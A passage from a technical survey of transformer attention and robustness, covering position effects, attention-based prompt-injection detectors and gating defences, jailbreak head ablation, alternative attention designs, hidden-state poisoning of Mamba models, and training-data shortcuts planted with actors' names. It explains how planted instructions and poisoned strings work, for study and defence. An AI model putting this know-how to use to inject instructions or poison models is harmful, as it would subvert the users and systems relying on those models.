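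The effect of position also depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that accuracy was lowest in the middle for questions about words and paragraphs. But when filling in a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle, apparently because they relied on overlapping words and simple connectors.

A model's accuracy can depend on where the evidence appears and what other text is in the input. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) studied an encoder, a model in which every token can attend to every other. In an input with 800 tokens of boilerplate, its accuracy was 62% when the evidence came first, 42% when it was in the middle and 51% when it came last. Another version of the model was 76% accurate with boilerplate and 80% with encyclopedia text, but only 44% with similarly formatted examples from other tasks. Competition for attention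 would explain this drop if tokens in similar formats get similar attention scores, but these accuracy figures don't show where the attention went.

Longer inputs can lower accuracy even when they contain no distracting text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced the irrelevant text with whitespace and put the evidence in the best positions, but accuracy still fell as inputs grew. Thinning of attention could explain this, since whitespace tokens also take a share of the attention weight, but so could other effects of length. In a smaller test, *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found almost no loss of accuracy between 10 and 30 documents when the relevant one came first. That test covered only one model, and 30 documents may be too few to reveal the problem.

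### Instructions planted in the input

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in text that a model will read. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a sentence telling the model to do something else. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) examined attention from the last token of the input, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. When the input contained a planted instruction, certain heads shifted their attention from the user's instruction to the planted one.

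They turned this shift into a detector, also called Attention Tracker. To choose the heads, they compared 30 harmless sentences with versions that contained a simple planted instruction, and kept a head only if

$$\mu_{\text{normal}}-4\sigma_{\text{normal}}>\mu_{\text{attack}}+4\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the user's instruction. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of heads passed, or three out of 1,024. The detector averages the attention that the chosen heads give to the user's instruction, and flags the input if the average is low.

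The results use AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on two sets of mostly short inputs, across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

The detector did much worse on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested the same five models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in the output of tools such as banking software. The average AUROC was 0.57, though on only 51 samples. In Qwen2-1.5B, 42% of the heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention during attacks, the opposite of the pattern the detector relies on. Attention still contained useful information about the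 attacks, but in different heads. A classifier that used all the heads reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo, but no more than 0.65 after training on other datasets.

Attention Tracker can also reject inputs that would have done no harm. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to classify the sentiment of 500 inputs containing planted instructions. With one of the weaker prompts they tried, the model ignored the planted instruction in 322 cases, but Attention Tracker rejected all of them. Qin and colleagues therefore trained one classifier to recognise planted instructions and another to predict whether the model would obey them. The first typically used about 10 attention heads and the second 100 to 300, with little overlap. Together, the classifiers rejected only 12.4% of the attacks that the model would have resisted, and they missed successful attacks in 1.6% of the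 500 inputs.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested an adapted version of Attention Tracker on two recent MoE models. The table shows its AUROC against the same 1,000 harmless inputs.

| Model | All attacks | Attacks the model obeyed | Attacks it resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The shift of attention therefore occurs in MoE models too, and it is tied more closely to whether the model obeys an attack than to whether an attack is present. Part of the result for Gemma may arise because Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions containing an extra instruction. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma. For Qwen they make up only 53 of 800, too few to explain most of the gap.

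*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found that some adversarial strings also work by drawing an unusual amount of attention away from the user's prompt.

### Testing whether attention is the cause

A detector can work even if the shift in attention doesn't cause the model to obey the planted text. The wording of an attack might affect both attention and obedience, for example, or attention might shift only after other parts of the model have treated that text as a command. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) therefore recommends ablation, which means removing an attention head's output to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

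*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) used ablation to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Broad measures of where attention went did not explain when the model complied. Small changes to a head's scores or output had weak and inconsistent effects, even in heads that mattered. Completely removing carefully chosen heads reduced harmful compliance and left harmless behaviour mostly intact. Those heads therefore contributed to the failures, but ablation removes everything a head does, so it can't show that the attention weights in particular were responsible.

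Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, intervened on the weights alone. Their method labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format, and each head learns how far to turn down each kind:

$$\tilde a_j=\frac{\gamma_{c_j}e^{s_j}}{\sum_m\gamma_{c_m}e^{s_m}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the usual score of token $j$, $c_j$ is its label, and $\gamma$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1. In the ten-token example, the irrelevant token's weight would fall from 0.69 to 0.18 if its gate were 0.1 and the other gates were 1. Training adjusted only these gates, which amount to 18,432 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B, using examples that rewarded answers to the user's instruction over answers to a planted one.

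They then trained language models to write successful attacks. The table shows the success rate of the best attacker against each version, including SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (MoE) | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (dense) | 99% | 82% | 1% |

An attacker with full access to the gated GPT-OSS-20B could still succeed, but needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate.

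This is the strongest evidence here that attention weights affect whether a model obeys planted text. Some effect was certain, because information in that text can reach the answer only through attention. Blocking all attention to the web page would stop every attack but would also leave the model unable to read the page. The more informative result is that the gates could stop most attacks and still let the model do its work. On AgentDojo without attacks, Llama completed 59% of its tasks with the gates and 54% without them. But on AgentDyn, where outside text can contain instructions that the model should follow, its success rate fell from 34% to 18% with the gates.

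More attention to planted text isn't always harmful. Most of the gates reduced heads' attention to untrusted tokens, but a minority increased it. Shilov and colleagues tested the two groups separately in GPT-OSS-20B, on a task where the model had to summarise emails and report any planted instructions. The model reported 11% of the planted instructions without gates, 28% with only the gates that increased attention to untrusted text, and 3.6% with only the gates that reduced it. It obeyed fewer than 1% of them in every version, so the test gives little information about obedience. The results suggest that some heads help a model recognise an attack by attending to it more.

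## Whether other forms of attention are more robust

Researchers developed most alternatives to standard attention to save computation or improve predictions, and they have tested few of them for robustness. Some are less affected by irrelevant text or noise inside the network. But none of those discussed here has proved more robust than standard attention in a controlled test against adversarial text, and state-space models seem to have a weakness of their own.

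### Differential attention

A standard head gives some weight to every token, however irrelevant. *Differential Transformer* (2024) tries to remove this background by computing two sets of attention weights and subtracting one from the other:

$$\Bigl(\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(Q_1K_1^\top/\sqrt d\bigr)-\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(Q_2K_2^\top/\sqrt d\bigr)\Bigr)V$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $\lambda$ is a learned number. Suppose the first set gives a relevant token a weight of 0.37 and nine irrelevant tokens 0.07 each, while the second gives all ten 0.10. With $\lambda=0.7$, subtracting $\lambda$ times the second set's weights from the first's leaves the relevant token with 0.30 and the irrelevant tokens with zero. A normalisation step then rescales the head's output.

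Noise cancelling works only if irrelevant tokens get similar weights in both sets of attention weights, and the formula doesn't guarantee this. *NDT* (2026) questions the noise-cancelling explanation and suggests that the two sets specialise in different aspects of the text.

The measurements are more persuasive than the explanation. *Differential Transformer* compared two language models with about 2.8 billion parameters and the same training. The differential model had half as many heads, which kept the parameter counts and theoretical computation equal. In practice, *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) found differential attention considerably slower and more memory-intensive. In one test, the models read a 4,000-token text containing hidden sentences that each assigned a number to a city, then had to give the numbers for one or two of the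 cities.

| Cities in the text | Cities asked about | Standard accuracy | Differential accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 85% | 92% |
| 4 | 2 | 62% | 84% |
| 6 | 2 | 55% | 85% |

The extra cities act as distractors, and they hurt the standard model far more than the differential model. *Shared DIFF Transformer* (Cang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reprints attention figures that are consistent with this. The standard model put 3% to 9% of its attention on the answer, depending on where the answer was, and the differential model put 27% to 40% on it.

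Differential attention also made models less sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. When the two models learned to classify questions from examples, reshuffling the examples changed the standard model's accuracy much more than the differential model's. Cang and colleagues report that their variant, in which the two sets of weights share most of their parameters, reduces this fluctuation by a further 34% or 42%, depending on how the prompt arranges the examples. However, the caption of the graph behind these numbers names a different model, so they should be treated with some caution.

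A third advantage is that differential attention works better in low-precision arithmetic. Large outliers make rounding errors worse, and the largest attention score was 318 in the standard model but 39 in the differential one. With scores rounded to 4 bits, the differential model was about 25% more accurate on a test of commonsense sentence completion.

Subtraction can also amplify a change in the input. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gradients of the two sets of weights with respect to the input, and $\theta$ for the angle between them:

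$$\|g_1-\lambda g_2\|^2=\|g_1\|^2+\lambda^2\|g_2\|^2-2\lambda\|g_1\|\|g_2\|\cos\theta$$

If the two gradients have equal length and $\lambda=0.8$, the difference is 0.2 times as sensitive as the first set alone when they point the same way, 1.28 times when they are at right angles, and 1.8 times when they point in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training favours opposite directions, because the first set has to gain weight on relevant tokens where the second loses it.

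In image classifiers with a single attention layer, attacks succeeded more often against differential attention. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range succeeded 41% of the time when $\lambda$ started at 0.5 and 85% when it started at 0.8, although accuracy on clean images was nearly the same. The success rate fell to 42% when $\lambda$ started at 0.95, which the formula alone doesn't predict.

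The effect also depended on depth. As Takahashi and colleagues added layers, up to 12, the weak attack became less successful against differential attention than against standard attention, but a stronger attack defeated both. They attribute the improvement to noise being cancelled again at every layer, but they assume this cancellation in their theory rather than derive it. They also compared CLIP, a large pretrained model that matches images with text, with a differential version. The differential version was more vulnerable on one dataset, and the difference was small on the other.

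These results are consistent with the earlier ones, since a model can ignore distractors well and still react strongly to a change designed to mislead it. The 2.8-billion-parameter language models have 28 layers, so the one-layer image results are a poor guide to them. No published study appears to have tested differential and standard language models on adversarial text. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have also revised the design for production-scale models, partly by giving the second set of queries extra parameters, so results for the original may not apply to the revised version.

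### Gated attention

A gate lets a head reduce its output directly, without needing an attention sink. In the version that worked best for Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, the head's output becomes

$$o_i'=o_i\odot\sigma(W_gx_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the current token's vector, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With a gate of 0.05, the head contributes a twentieth of its usual output, whichever tokens it attended to.

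Qiu and colleagues compared MoE models with 15 billion total parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The gate reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. It also improved predictions more than adding four experts did, although the experts added twice as many parameters as the gate. A gate on the values reduced extreme activations almost as much but left 29.7% of the attention on the first token, so an attention sink can form without large activations.

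A nearly closed gate limits how much one token can affect another. This may offset the loss of attention sinks, which Barbero and colleagues argue slow the spread of changes between tokens. The danger they found came from removing a sink from a model that had learned to depend on it, whereas a gated model learns to work without one.

The gate helped most clearly when Qiu and colleagues changed the models after training. On RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and tracking in long texts, the gated and standard models were about equal at 32,000 tokens, with scores of 79.8 and 79.5. The researchers then adjusted how both models encode position so that they could accept 128,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the standard model 31.7. The adjustment also lowered their scores at 32,000 tokens, to 72.9 for the gated model and 37.9 for the standard one. Qiu and colleagues suggest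 that the sinks failed to adapt to the new encoding. These results are evidence of robustness to one kind of distribution shift, though *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that newer models accept much longer inputs than these.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use a simpler device called a sink logit, a learned number $b$ for each head that enters the denominator of softmax:

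$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}$$

The effect is the same as adding an imaginary token with score $b$ and a value of zero. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this equals multiplying the ordinary weights by a gate of $\sigma\bigl(\ln\sum_m e^{s_{im}}-b\bigr)$. With ten scores of 0 and $b=3.7$, the gate is 0.20. If the score of one irrelevant token rises by 3, the gate rises to 0.42. A strong distractor can therefore raise the gate and let more of its own value through, while the gate of Qiu and colleagues depends only on the current token.

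Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, tested several such devices under noise. Wang trained small language models that differed only in their attention, then added noise, taken from the value vectors of unrelated text, to the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors. The table shows how much the noise raised the loss of the models with 124 million parameters. The noise level is relative to the median length of the head's value vectors.

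| Attention | Noise 0.4 | Noise 0.8 | Noise 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.11 | 2.63 | 4.95 |
| Sink logit | 0.02 | 0.13 | 3.16 |
| Gate set by the value's length | 0.04 | 4.40 | 6.82 |
| Gate set by the value's content | 0.03 | 0.26 | 1.89 |
| Sink logit and content gate | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1.77 |

The sink logit helps because it reduces the model's attention to the corrupted material, which was 20% compared with 36% in the standard model. The gates filter what the model reads. A gate based only on length does worse than no gate once the noise makes a vector long enough to pass.

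The test may exaggerate the weakness of standard attention. Standard models learn short value vectors for their sinks, so the noise tends to affect tokens that receive a lot of attention. Wang also tested only one trained model of each design. Still, the sink logit and the combined design also did better than standard attention at 350 million parameters. *From Language to Behavior* (2026) found a similar pattern in a recommendation model. Standard attention degraded fastest under noise, and gating both the values and the output worked best.

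No one seems to have compared language models with gated and standard attention in a controlled test on typos or adversarial text. GPT-OSS-20B has a sink logit, and the best attacker that Shilov and colleagues trained against it succeeded 97% of the time when the model had no other defence. The sink logit clearly wasn't enough to protect the model, though this result doesn't show whether it helped a little.

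### Robust statistics and reshaped distances

Attention resembles kernel regression, a statistical method that estimates a quantity by averaging known examples, with more weight on nearby ones. Statisticians have long had techniques to keep outliers from dominating such averages, and some researchers have applied them to attention.

*Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (2022) reduces the weight of tokens whose vectors are far from the others by using loss functions, such as the Huber loss, that penalise large deviations less than squared error does. Under the Huber loss, a vector within a chosen distance of the bulk keeps its full weight, and a vector at four times that distance keeps a quarter. Because the weights and the location of the bulk depend on each other, the method updates each in turn until they settle. This should help against strange inserted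 tokens, but it may also reduce the weight of a relevant token that is unusual, such as a name that appears once in a long document. It should help less against an attacker who writes text that looks ordinary.

*Elliptical Attention* (2024) changes how attention measures distance. L2 attention, described earlier, treats all directions alike, so the keys with a given score form a sphere around the query. Elliptical attention stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Up to scaling, the score is

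$$-(q-k)^\top M(q-k)$$

where the matrix $M$ sets how much each direction counts. An offset of 0.5 lowers the score by 1 in a direction with weight 4, but by only 0.06 in a direction with weight 0.25. The head is therefore less sensitive to noise in directions with low weight and more sensitive in the others, so the benefit depends on choosing the weights well.

*QUEST* (2026) presents a related design that places all keys on a sphere. Following the researchers behind elliptical attention, it tests robustness by replacing random words in Wikipedia articles with "AAA". In a language model with 44 million parameters, replacing 1.5% of the words raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, from 34.1 to 41.6 with standard attention and from 34.0 to 41.5 with QUEST. Replacing 5% raised it to 60.9 and 61.1, respectively. The difference between the two designs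 is negligible, and replacing words with "AAA" is a poor stand-in for typos or deliberate attacks. There appear to be no controlled comparisons of any of the three designs in large deployed language models.

### Sparse and sliding-window attention

In sliding-window attention, a token can attend only to the last $W$ tokens. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) gives the output as

$$o_t=\sum_{j=\max(1,\,t-W+1)}^{t}a_{tj}v_j$$

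and the softmax covers the same tokens. A distractor outside the window can't take any weight directly, and attention can't thin out beyond what $W$ tokens allow, however long the text is. The drawback is that relevant tokens outside the window are also out of reach. Information can still move about one window further with each layer, provided that the tokens in between pass it on.

Adding a sliding window to a model trained without one can severely reduce its performance, because the model loses its attention sinks once the window moves past the first tokens. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) calls this drop catastrophic and describes a simple fix, which is to keep the first four tokens always visible.

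Keeping the first tokens visible can't restore evidence that an attention window cuts off. *SparseD* (2025) imposed a window on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, and the model's average RULER score at 4,000 tokens fell from 90.1 to 41.5. Keeping the first tokens visible raised it only to 43.9. Accuracy on the simplest retrieval task fell from 100% to 26%, while the score for finding the most frequent words rose slightly. SparseD's own method, which is more selective about what it drops, scored 89.8.

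Sparse attention can instead learn or calculate which tokens to read. *Why Attend to Everything?* (2026) reports that a 124-million-parameter model predicted text better with learned restrictions than with full attention, and argues that the restrictions remove noise from irrelevant tokens. This result concerns prediction quality and may not hold for larger models. *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* (2026) applied a sparse method to existing Llama and Qwen models. In one test, a Llama model that read 1.5% of the keys scored 25.2 instead of 27.8. With only 50 samples, the confidence interval ran from a loss of 8.2 points to a gain of 1.4, so the test can't rule out a substantial loss.

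According to *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), a model trained with a window may neglect distant text because it learns local patterns faster than distant ones. The paper's design therefore handles recent tokens in a separate branch with its own keys and values.

Choosing tokens by score also creates a sharp cutoff, as MoE routing does. A tiny change in the input can push a token across the cutoff, so its contribution appears or vanishes abruptly. The jump will be small if tokens near the cutoff have little weight, but not every method ensures that. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (Huang et al., 2026) combines a cutoff with differential attention and sets more than 99% of the weights to exactly zero. The paper proves that the expected number of irrelevant tokens above the cutoff stays bounded as the text grows, which addresses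 the problem of attention being spread too thinly over long texts. The proof covers tokens that pass the cutoff by chance, but an attacker would search for tokens that pass it. There seems to be no controlled test comparing sparse and full attention under typos, planted instructions or adversarial strings.

### Linear attention and state-space models

Standard attention keeps the key and value of every earlier token. Linear attention compresses them into a matrix $S_t$ of fixed size:

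$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_tq_t$$

In basic linear attention, each value has a weight of $k_j\cdot q_t$, without softmax's exponential, which makes it harder to pick out one token. If a relevant token has a score of 10 and 1,000 others have 0.1, the relevant token gets 95% of the total weight under softmax but only 9% under linear attention.

Theory supports this intuition in simplified settings. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) studies a task in which only one token matters. As the input grows, the error of linear attention approaches that of a model that ignores the input, while softmax attention can predict perfectly at any length. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained both kinds on prompts with 40 examples. On prompts with more examples, linear attention's error rose while softmax attention's kept falling. Practical linear models add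 gates and other ways to update their memory, so they may do better than these basic versions.

State-space models also have a fixed-size memory, but they let old information fade:

$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t,\qquad y_t=C_th_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the memory, or state, $x_t$ is the input and $y_t$ is the output. In Mamba, the best-known design, $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the current token, so how fast the model forgets depends on the text. If $A_t$ halves the state at each step, the contribution of earlier tokens shrinks to 1.6% of its original size after six tokens. An attention head could still access those earlier tokens directly, but a state-space model has no other copy of them.

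Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, showed that short strings can exploit this. Their best six-token string left the state of Mamba's first layer almost the same whatever text came before, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. They also built a benchmark of 240 true-or-false questions about scientific abstracts, with an attack phrase placed after the relevant abstract. On average, seven such phrases in ordinary language reduced the accuracy of Mamba-2.8B from 62% to about 55%, when random guessing would score 50%.

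Pythia-2.8B, a transformer with the same size and training data as the Mamba model, would have been an excellent control, but it scored only 52% without any attack, so its score had almost no room to fall. SmolLM3-3B, a more capable transformer, stayed above 99% under every phrase, but its different training data or its instruction training could explain that resistance. The experiments therefore show that Mamba has this weakness, but not how much of the gap comes from architecture. The mechanism does give a good reason to expect less of the weakness in transformers.

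Other comparisons also favour softmax attention, but none of them tested a language model on natural text:

- *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) used small models on synthetic data. Softmax attention and Mamba had similar accuracy overall, but outliers close to the question hurt Mamba more unless its training had prepared it for them. Linear attention failed sharply when more than half of the examples were outliers.
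- *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) attacked two forecasting models along their gradients. Mamba's error grew 17-fold and the transformer's less than twofold. Neither model could forecast returns to begin with, and the study declines to rank their robustness.

It is unclear whether transformers handle typos better or worse than Mamba and similar models, because no controlled comparison seems to exist. Such a comparison would need to use the same tokenizer for every model. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers which keep whole words together tend to make models more vulnerable to typos, since one wrong letter can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

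### Hybrids

Hybrid models combine state-space layers with some attention layers, which can recover information that the state has lost. Le Mercier and colleagues tested Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters and seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. It answered almost every question correctly under the phrases that had hurt Mamba. But its accuracy collapsed under some strings optimised with full access to a model's internals, while the pure transformers held up. Similar strings also made Jamba more likely to obey planted instructions. Its few attention layers therefore protected it only from the cruder attacks. The comparison is somewhat biased towards transformers, because the attack exploits a state that they don't have. A search aimed at attention might find other strings that work on them.

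*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also found that attention helps, this time in classifiers. Pure state-space models gained little from adversarial training. Adding attention gave them a better balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy than adding other components did.

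## How attention heads and routers carry shortcuts

A model that has learned a shortcut, such as treating the word "not" as a sign of contradiction, can fail on a clear, ordinary input. Attention heads can carry the word's influence to the position where the model makes its prediction, and a router could contribute by sending the word to particular experts. Experiments have shown much about the role of heads but very little about the role of routers.

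### An actor's name as a shortcut

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a shortcut through a language model. They trained GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted actors' names into a few of the training reviews, so that one actor, such as Morgan Freeman, appeared in positive reviews and another, such as Adam Sandler, in negative ones. In their main setting, they altered 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3% (the paper gives 0.03% in one place).

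They then tested each review with its original name, with the "positive" actor and with the "negative" actor. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four models that each learned a different pair of actors.

| Reviews | Original name | "Positive" actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84 | 97 | 54 |
| Negative | 70 | 33 | 87 |

A misleading name cut accuracy from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative ones. The effect varied widely between pairs of actors. On negative reviews, the "positive" actor lowered one model's accuracy by 24 points and another's by 51. The effect also depended on how often the names appeared in training. When they appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the models correctly classified only 1% to 7% of negative reviews with the "positive" actor. At 0.1%, two models lost about 15 points on these reviews and the other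 two lost less than one.

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible. They ran the model on a positive review that named the "negative" actor, but replaced one component's output with its output for a neutral name of the same length. If the score of the correct label rose, that component had been passing on the shortcut. Three attention heads in the last two layers had most of the direct effect, and one had far more than the other two. This head attended more to the shortcut name than to random names, and its output directly favoured one label.

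The heads depended on earlier feed-forward layers, especially the first. These layers apparently add features to the name's vector, which the late heads then use to push the model's prediction at the last token toward a label. Some heads had to be involved, because only attention moves information between tokens. It is more informative that so few heads mattered, and that they promoted a label directly instead of passing the name on for later layers to combine with the rest of the review.

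Eshuijs and colleagues then tested how much of the behaviour this circuit explains. They gave the model reviews with a neutral name and patched in only the circuit's activations for the "negative" actor. On positive reviews, putting the actor's name in the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, while patching the circuit lowered it by 11, or 57% of the effect. On negative reviews, where the name agrees with the label, patching reproduced 69% of the accuracy gain, so the rest of the effect must pass through other parts of the model.

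Disabling the heads that pushed hardest towards a label reduced the average accuracy loss caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on positive reviews with the "negative" actor, and from 32% to 62% on negative reviews with the "positive" actor. Accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point, so the model didn't need these heads to judge ordinary reviews.

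The same analysis can point to shortcuts that nobody planted. For each input token $i$, Eshuijs and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{HTA}(i)=\sum_h a^h_{Ti}\;\mathrm{LD}(x_iW^h)$$

where $a^h_{Ti}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives token $i$ from the last position, $x_iW^h$ is what the head would copy from that token, and LD measures how far this favours one label over the other. A token with an attention weight of 0.6 and a label difference of 2 scores 1.2. In a review that ended with "Rating: 4/10", the highest score went to "10", the point at which the rating becomes clear. Two standard attribution methods gave the rating little importance.

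Weaker shortcuts may be harder to remove this way. As the names became rarer in training, the shortcut involved more components, and the most important head no longer responded very differently to the shortcut name than to a random one. The experiments covered only actors' names, which appear in one place in the text. A shortcut based on how many words two sentences share could work quite differently.

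### Finding and weakening shortcuts

A feature can predict the label in the training data without the model using it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a classifier uses such features. The system prompts a language model to propose surface patterns as small programs, such as a test for whether the second sentence contains "never", and keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate samples of the data. It then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the system counts the pattern as a shortcut the classifier uses.

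They applied this to MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The system selected ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa, a later encoder, used six. Neither model used the pattern with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of contradiction by about 10. The measured drop can overstate the effect of any single pattern, because an edit often removes several at once.

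Researchers often measure reliance on word overlap with HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which overlap is misleading. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", although both use the same words. Random guessing scores 50%. Ravuru and Srivastava raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 65% with two changes to training. They trained BERT alongside a small model that received only the shortcut features, so BERT gained less from learning what the small model already predicted. They also gave more weight to examples with unusual combinations of feature and label.

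*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) intervenes on attention instead and needs no list of shortcuts. The method first trains a BERT model with an extra penalty for confident mistakes. A second model then learns from the first one's predictions while random masking hides some attention positions, so that it doesn't always rely on the same ones. Another penalty pulls its remaining attention weights towards the first model's. For text, masking 20% of the positions worked best.

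MiMu raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 70.7% with little change on ordinary MNLI data. On PAWS, which contains question pairs with nearly identical wording, accuracy rose from 23% to 55% on pairs with different meanings but fell from 85% to 70% on true duplicates. The mean of the two rose from 54% to 62%, so the model was not just answering "different" more often.

An ablation suggests that the second stage matters most. Without it, accuracy was 65.5% on HANS and 21% on the non-duplicates in PAWS. But that stage combines masking, attention alignment, learning from the first model and a final adjustment of confidence, so the ablation can't show how much of the gain came from attention.

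### When a shortcut absorbs the training signal

A shortcut can also do harm when it always gives the right answer during training. The path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024, is a clear example. The model receives a list of connections, in random order, that form a star, with several arms of equal length leading out from one start node. It also receives the start node and the end of one arm, and must write out that arm from start to end.

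Suppose the start is 29, the end is 2 and the correct arm is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. The only hard step is choosing 12, because the model has to trace the connections back from 2 to find the right arm. It can copy 29 and 2 from the question. Standard training gives the model the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each new one, so it can find 6 by looking up a single connection from 12, and then 59 in the same way. Searching therefore helps the model predict only one of the five tokens. Standard models learn the lookup and guess the arm, so with five arms they succeed about 20% of the time.

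*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that small transformers can learn the task after modest changes to training. One change hides or replaces some of the earlier nodes, which makes the lookup unreliable. Another trains the model to rank all the nodes still to come. But the model also learned the task with the lookup fully available, if training included easier versions of the same search. Frydenlund created these by varying the length of the arms, or by naming a random node on the arm instead of its end. If the named node is 12, the model only has to copy it, and if it is 6, the model has to trace back one connection.

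Frydenlund therefore concludes that training must break the real task into steps the model can learn, and that removing the shortcut isn't essential. All of these methods became less reliable with longer or more arms, so they may not work on larger problems.

The attention mask can also make the real solution harder to learn, though it doesn't create the lookup. Because a token can attend only to earlier ones, the model needs different procedures depending on which of two neighbouring connections comes first in the list. When Frydenlund kept the connections within each arm in order, standard training could succeed.

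This falls well short of a general theory of which solutions transformers learn first. One proposal concerns sensitivity, meaning how easily changing a single token changes the correct answer. The standard hard case is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones, so changing any digit reverses the answer. Frydenlund earlier suggested that path-star is hard because everything depends on the one token that names the end of the arm. If so, naming several nodes should have helped more than naming one random node, but it helped less. The extra nodes may have added noise, so the question remains open.

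### Whether attention causes shortcuts

Attention must carry any shortcut in which a word at one position affects a prediction at another. But most of the evidence suggests that the data and training, rather than attention, make models more likely to learn shortcuts.

BERT and RoBERTa have nearly the same architecture, but RoBERTa had much more pretraining. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa used fewer shortcuts on MNLI and scored 74% on HANS, against 52% for BERT. It had no such advantage on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of certain groups of people correlate with toxicity. Its accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of group and label was 56%, slightly below BERT's 59%. Models with the same kind of attention can therefore differ in how much they rely on shortcuts, and which model relies on them more can depend on the shortcut.

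Retraining only the final classification layer raised these worst-group scores to 72% for both models. The attention layers stayed frozen, so they already supplied enough information for a better decision, but the original final layer used it poorly. The same method did not help on MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new final layer can't correct for word-order patterns spread across three labels.

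Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) made a wider comparison in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*. They trained eight transformers on the same datasets with known shortcuts, first normally and then with their remedy, InterpoLL. InterpoLL blends the representation of a typical example with that of an example that has the same label but contradicts the shortcut. The table shows accuracy on HANS for six of the models.

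| Model | Type | Normal training | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Encoder | 73.8% | 78.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 74.7% | 80.1% |
| T5-large | Encoder-decoder | 77.8% | 82.9% |
| T5-3B | Encoder-decoder | 78.9% | 84.5% |
| GPT-2 medium | Decoder | 61.2% | 67.8% |
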